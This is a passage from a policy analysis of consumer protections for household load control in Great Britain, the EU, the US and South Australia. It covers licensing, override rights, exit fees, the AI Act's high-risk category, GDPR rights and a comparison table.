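A company must not impose unduly onerous steps or an unreasonably long notice period on customers who want to leave. It also may not obstruct a switch that is technically possible and that another provider will accept. An exit fee can't exceed the company's direct economic loss, including its loss on equipment that came with the service. For example, if a company supplied a £600 charger on credit and the customer has repaid £450, it could plausibly claim the remaining £150 but not add a £100 penalty.

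None of these duties sets a minimum temperature or a maximum length for an event. DESNZ also describes no limit on the reward a customer can lose by cancelling one event. A company that took away a whole year's credit for one cancellation might breach the general duty of fairness, but this will remain uncertain until Ofgem rules on a case.

### The override and the random delay

Some respondents wanted companies to be required to explain override rights before a customer signs. DESNZ refused because it sees the override as mainly the manufacturer's job. Separate regulations, which DESNZ has yet to finalise, will require manufacturers to provide an interface through which the resident can override load control from 31 December 2027. They will also require new electric heating appliances of the listed types to have smart functions.

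The rules apply to new products, so they don't require an override on a heat pump already in someone's home. Until the end of 2029, the current draft also exempts heating appliances that replace defective ones. In those homes, whether residents can override load control will depend on the contract and on Ofgem's *Load control consumer protection guidance* (2026). According to DESNZ, Ofgem expects companies to offer an override, explain how to use it and make sure customers can rely on it if load control malfunctions. But the guidance is advisory, and Ofgem can enforce only the licence.

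Car charging already has firmer rules. Britain's Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require new private charge points to wait for a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before they start or change their charging in response to a schedule or price. Without the delay, a million 7 kW chargers set for midnight would add 7 GW to demand at once. Spread over ten minutes, they would add about 0.7 GW a minute, which gives the grid operator time to respond. The owner can override the delay, for example if she needs to leave soon.

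The 2021 regulations also require a new charge point to come with a default schedule that avoids weekday peaks. When the owner first uses the charge point, it must offer her the chance to accept, change or remove that schedule. It must still be able to charge if it loses its internet connection. The owner must be able to see how much electricity it has used over the past 12 months. This usage record is the nearest thing in British law to the household record described earlier, but it doesn't show who asked for a delay or who earned money from the delay.

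### Agents that work only for the resident

DESNZ plans to exempt load control that benefits only the consumer. A company would qualify if it doesn't trade in the wholesale electricity market or sell flexibility to a grid operator, and has no contract with anyone who does either about how that load control is used. The consultation on this exemption closed on 7 September 2026, and the wording could still change.

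Without the exemption, the company behind a language-model agent would need a licence if the agent told a charger to start at half past midnight, because that is an instruction. The table applies the proposed test to five cases.

| Arrangement | Does the company need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A resident runs scheduling software on her own computer | No, because she is the user of the appliance |
| A company's agent charges her car in the cheapest hours and has no dealings with traders or grid operators | No |
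| The same company also sells its customers' flexibility to a grid operator | Yes |
| An energy supplier offers an identical agent | Yes, because the supplier trades in the wholesale market |
| An agent weakens an aggregator's command to keep her bedroom warm | Probably not, if its maker has no contract with the aggregator over that control |

In the fourth case, the supplier needs a licence even if nobody can show that its trading is connected to the agent. This makes the test easy to apply, since Ofgem can look up who trades and doesn't have to work out what a piece of software was meant to achieve.

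But an exempt agent can harm a resident just as much as a licensed one. In Jonah and colleagues' tests, some agents scheduled charging to end after the car had to leave, and would have done so whether or not anyone was selling flexibility. A customer of an exempt company gets none of the licence's protections on suitability, exit or complaints, and would have to rely on general consumer law, data protection law and the override on the device.

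The exemption also doesn't mean that an agent serves its user well. A maker could give comfort a low weight so that it can advertise bigger savings, and its agent would still count as working for the consumer. DESNZ exempts these agents because the licence exists to support flexibility that helps the electricity system. That is a reasonable place to start regulating, but it leaves out the agents that residents may trust most.

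### Objections to the licence

DESNZ received 34 responses and mostly doesn't identify who made each objection. Citizens Advice published its own response, which raised the concerns described earlier about people who need predictable warmth. DESNZ answers concerns about vulnerable customers by pointing to the duty to take extra care with them and to Ofgem's guidance and wider strategy on vulnerability, but none of these guarantees anyone a particular temperature.

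Several respondents objected that the first draft would have covered ordinary features, such as a manufacturer's server adjusting a heat pump to suit the weather. Some warned that manufacturers might remove smart features to avoid regulation. DESNZ accepted much of this, so it narrowed the definition of a Load Controller and proposed the exemption for control that serves only the consumer.

Energy suppliers already have a licence with similar duties, and many respondents said a second set would add cost without adding protection. Opponents feared that exempting suppliers from some conditions would create two levels of protection. DESNZ sided with the suppliers, and Ofgem intends to exempt those that offer load control to households from the new conditions on fairness, suitability, exit and exit fees. It can withdraw the exemption if problems appear. Many households may therefore be protected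 by the older supply licence instead, which should make little difference if the two licences stay aligned, as DESNZ intends.

One respondent argued that limiting exit fees could undermine companies that offer cheap equipment in return for a long contract. DESNZ kept the limit but lets companies recover losses on the equipment. Another respondent said that companies can't promise specific rewards when market prices are volatile. DESNZ conceded this point, so companies only have to tell customers the nature of a reward, such as bill credit, and not its amount.

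Thirteen respondents supported the 12-month gap between the first applications and the date when a licence becomes compulsory, and 13 opposed it. Critics feared that firms would have to stop work while they waited for Ofgem. In response, Ofgem decided to grant a licence automatically if it hasn't dealt with an application within nine months. This protects customers from suddenly losing a service, but a company could get a licence before Ofgem has finished checking it. A firm has to apply by about June 2027 for the nine months to run out before March 2028.

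DESNZ has not yet decided how to treat small firms. It estimates that a licence could cost some of them more than 10% of their revenue, and is considering an exemption for firms that control less than 1, 5, 10 or 35 megawatts. The highest threshold corresponds to about 10,500 heat pumps. One option would exempt only small Load Controllers, and another would also exempt small companies that hold contracts with households. Exempting only the Load Controllers seems better, because a resident with a cold bedroom needs the same protection however many customers her provider has.

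### The European Union: when a controller is high-risk

The AI Act (2024), the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating the supply of heating or electricity. The Act's recitals describe such components as protecting people, property or the infrastructure itself, and give water-pressure monitoring as an example.

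An ordinary home thermostat falls outside this category because it manages the temperature of one home and has no part in running the supply. For the same reason, so does software that schedules a dishwasher or a car charger for one household. A gas boiler's flame safety control could instead be high-risk under the rules on regulated products, but a thermostat that only signals the boiler to provide heat doesn't control flame safety.

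Controllers that serve many homes are harder to classify. AI that shuts a valve when pressure in a heat network gets too high would probably qualify as a safety component. The controller in Rottne probably wouldn't, because its purpose was to save fuel. A virtual power plant that controls a million thermostats is a less clear case. Its purpose is commercial, but a fault could switch them all on at once and threaten the grid. The Act's definition also includes parts whose failure endangers health or property, so a regulator could argue that such a system qualifies.

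The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as energy supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

The high-risk label would give residents only limited protection. Providers must build in logging and human oversight, which help engineers find out what went wrong. But the Act excludes the category that covers energy supply from both the right to an explanation of an individual decision and the duty on some organisations to assess a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it. If a high-risk controller turned down a tenant's heating, the tenant could not use the Act to demand the reason.

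### European rights over data and aggregators

Data protection law gives her another route. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Cooling a room by 1 °C for two hours almost certainly doesn't meet that test, but turning off a frail person's heating in January or removing a driver from a cheap charging scheme might.

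A company can still make such a decision automatically if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human to review the decision, give their point of view and contest it. A review can help a driver who has lost her discount, but it comes too late for someone whose bedroom was cold overnight. Britain relaxed its version of the rule in 2025, so companies there can now make most such decisions automatically if they provide similar safeguards.

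The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind these decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an automated credit check in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way the person can understand, and that providing a complex formula isn't enough. A resident could cite this ruling to ask what value the company's control system assigned to her comfort in a significant heating decision.

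A resident's rights against an aggregator come mainly from the EU's 2019 Electricity Directive, which each member state writes into its own law. She can sign up with an aggregator without her supplier's consent, and the supplier may not penalise her for it. The aggregator must fully inform her of its terms. She can get her demand-response data free on request at least once per billing period. Any fee for leaving a fixed-term contract early may not exceed the company's direct economic loss, the same limit Britain plans to use.

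The directive gives her no general right to cancel an event in progress. The rights it gives customers over aggregators apply only to electricity, so they wouldn't help tenants on a heat network.

### The United States

No federal law sets general terms for household load control. In 2020, the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered grid operators to open wholesale markets to companies that pool small devices, but the order does not cover how those companies treat households. State regulators approve many utility programmes, and the details are in the terms that customers accept.

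In its draft building standards for 2008, California's energy commission proposed requiring new homes to have thermostats that a utility could adjust by radio and that occupants could not override in an emergency. It dropped the requirement after a public outcry. The state's later standards for demand-response thermostats, as usually described, require that occupants be able to change the settings at any time, including during a demand-response event. The thermostat must also display that an event is in progress. If Colorado had had such a standard, its customers could have turned their air conditioning back up, at least on newer thermostats.

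Ohio's House Bill 427, introduced in 2025, is usually described as letting electricity companies run demand-response programmes for households that volunteer. But people who volunteer may still be unable to override an event, as Xcel's lockout showed. A bill like this protects residents much better if the right to override, including in an emergency, is written into the statute rather than into terms a utility can change.

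### Control without the household's agreement

Some places let a grid operator limit household devices without asking each time. Germany does this for car chargers and heat pumps, and South Australia does it for rooftop solar panels, which can produce so much electricity on sunny, mild days that the grid becomes hard to keep stable. Since September 2020, anyone who installs a new solar system in South Australia has had to appoint an agent able to disconnect it remotely in an emergency. The authorities first used this power in March 2021.

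A household can choose its agent but can't cancel a disconnection. While its panels are off, it loses some export income and has to buy electricity, which costs very little for an hour or two. A compulsory rule is much easier to defend here than for heating because nobody's home gets colder. The rule also applies to every new system, so people who would refuse don't leave the burden to their neighbours.

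The table compares the four sets of rules using the questions from the first section. The British column includes rules that have not taken effect yet.

| Question | Great Britain: licence and appliance rules | European Union | California: thermostat standard | South Australia: solar rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Left to contract | Left to contract | Left to contract | The law: a stable grid |
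| Who sets the limits? | Left to contract, with duties of fairness and suitability | Left to contract | Left to contract, though the occupant can change the settings | The law: new solar systems only |
| Who starts an action? | A licensed or exempt company, under a contract | A company the customer chooses, without her supplier's consent | Left to contract | The agent, on official instruction |
| Who can stop it? | The resident, through an override on new appliances; she can also leave the service | Left to contract during an event; she can change aggregator | The occupant, at any time | Not the household |
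| Who can see what was done? | The owner sees a year of charging history; the rest is left to contract and data protection law | The customer, on request, through her demand-response and personal data | The occupant sees that an event is in progress; the rest is left to contract | Largely left to the agent |
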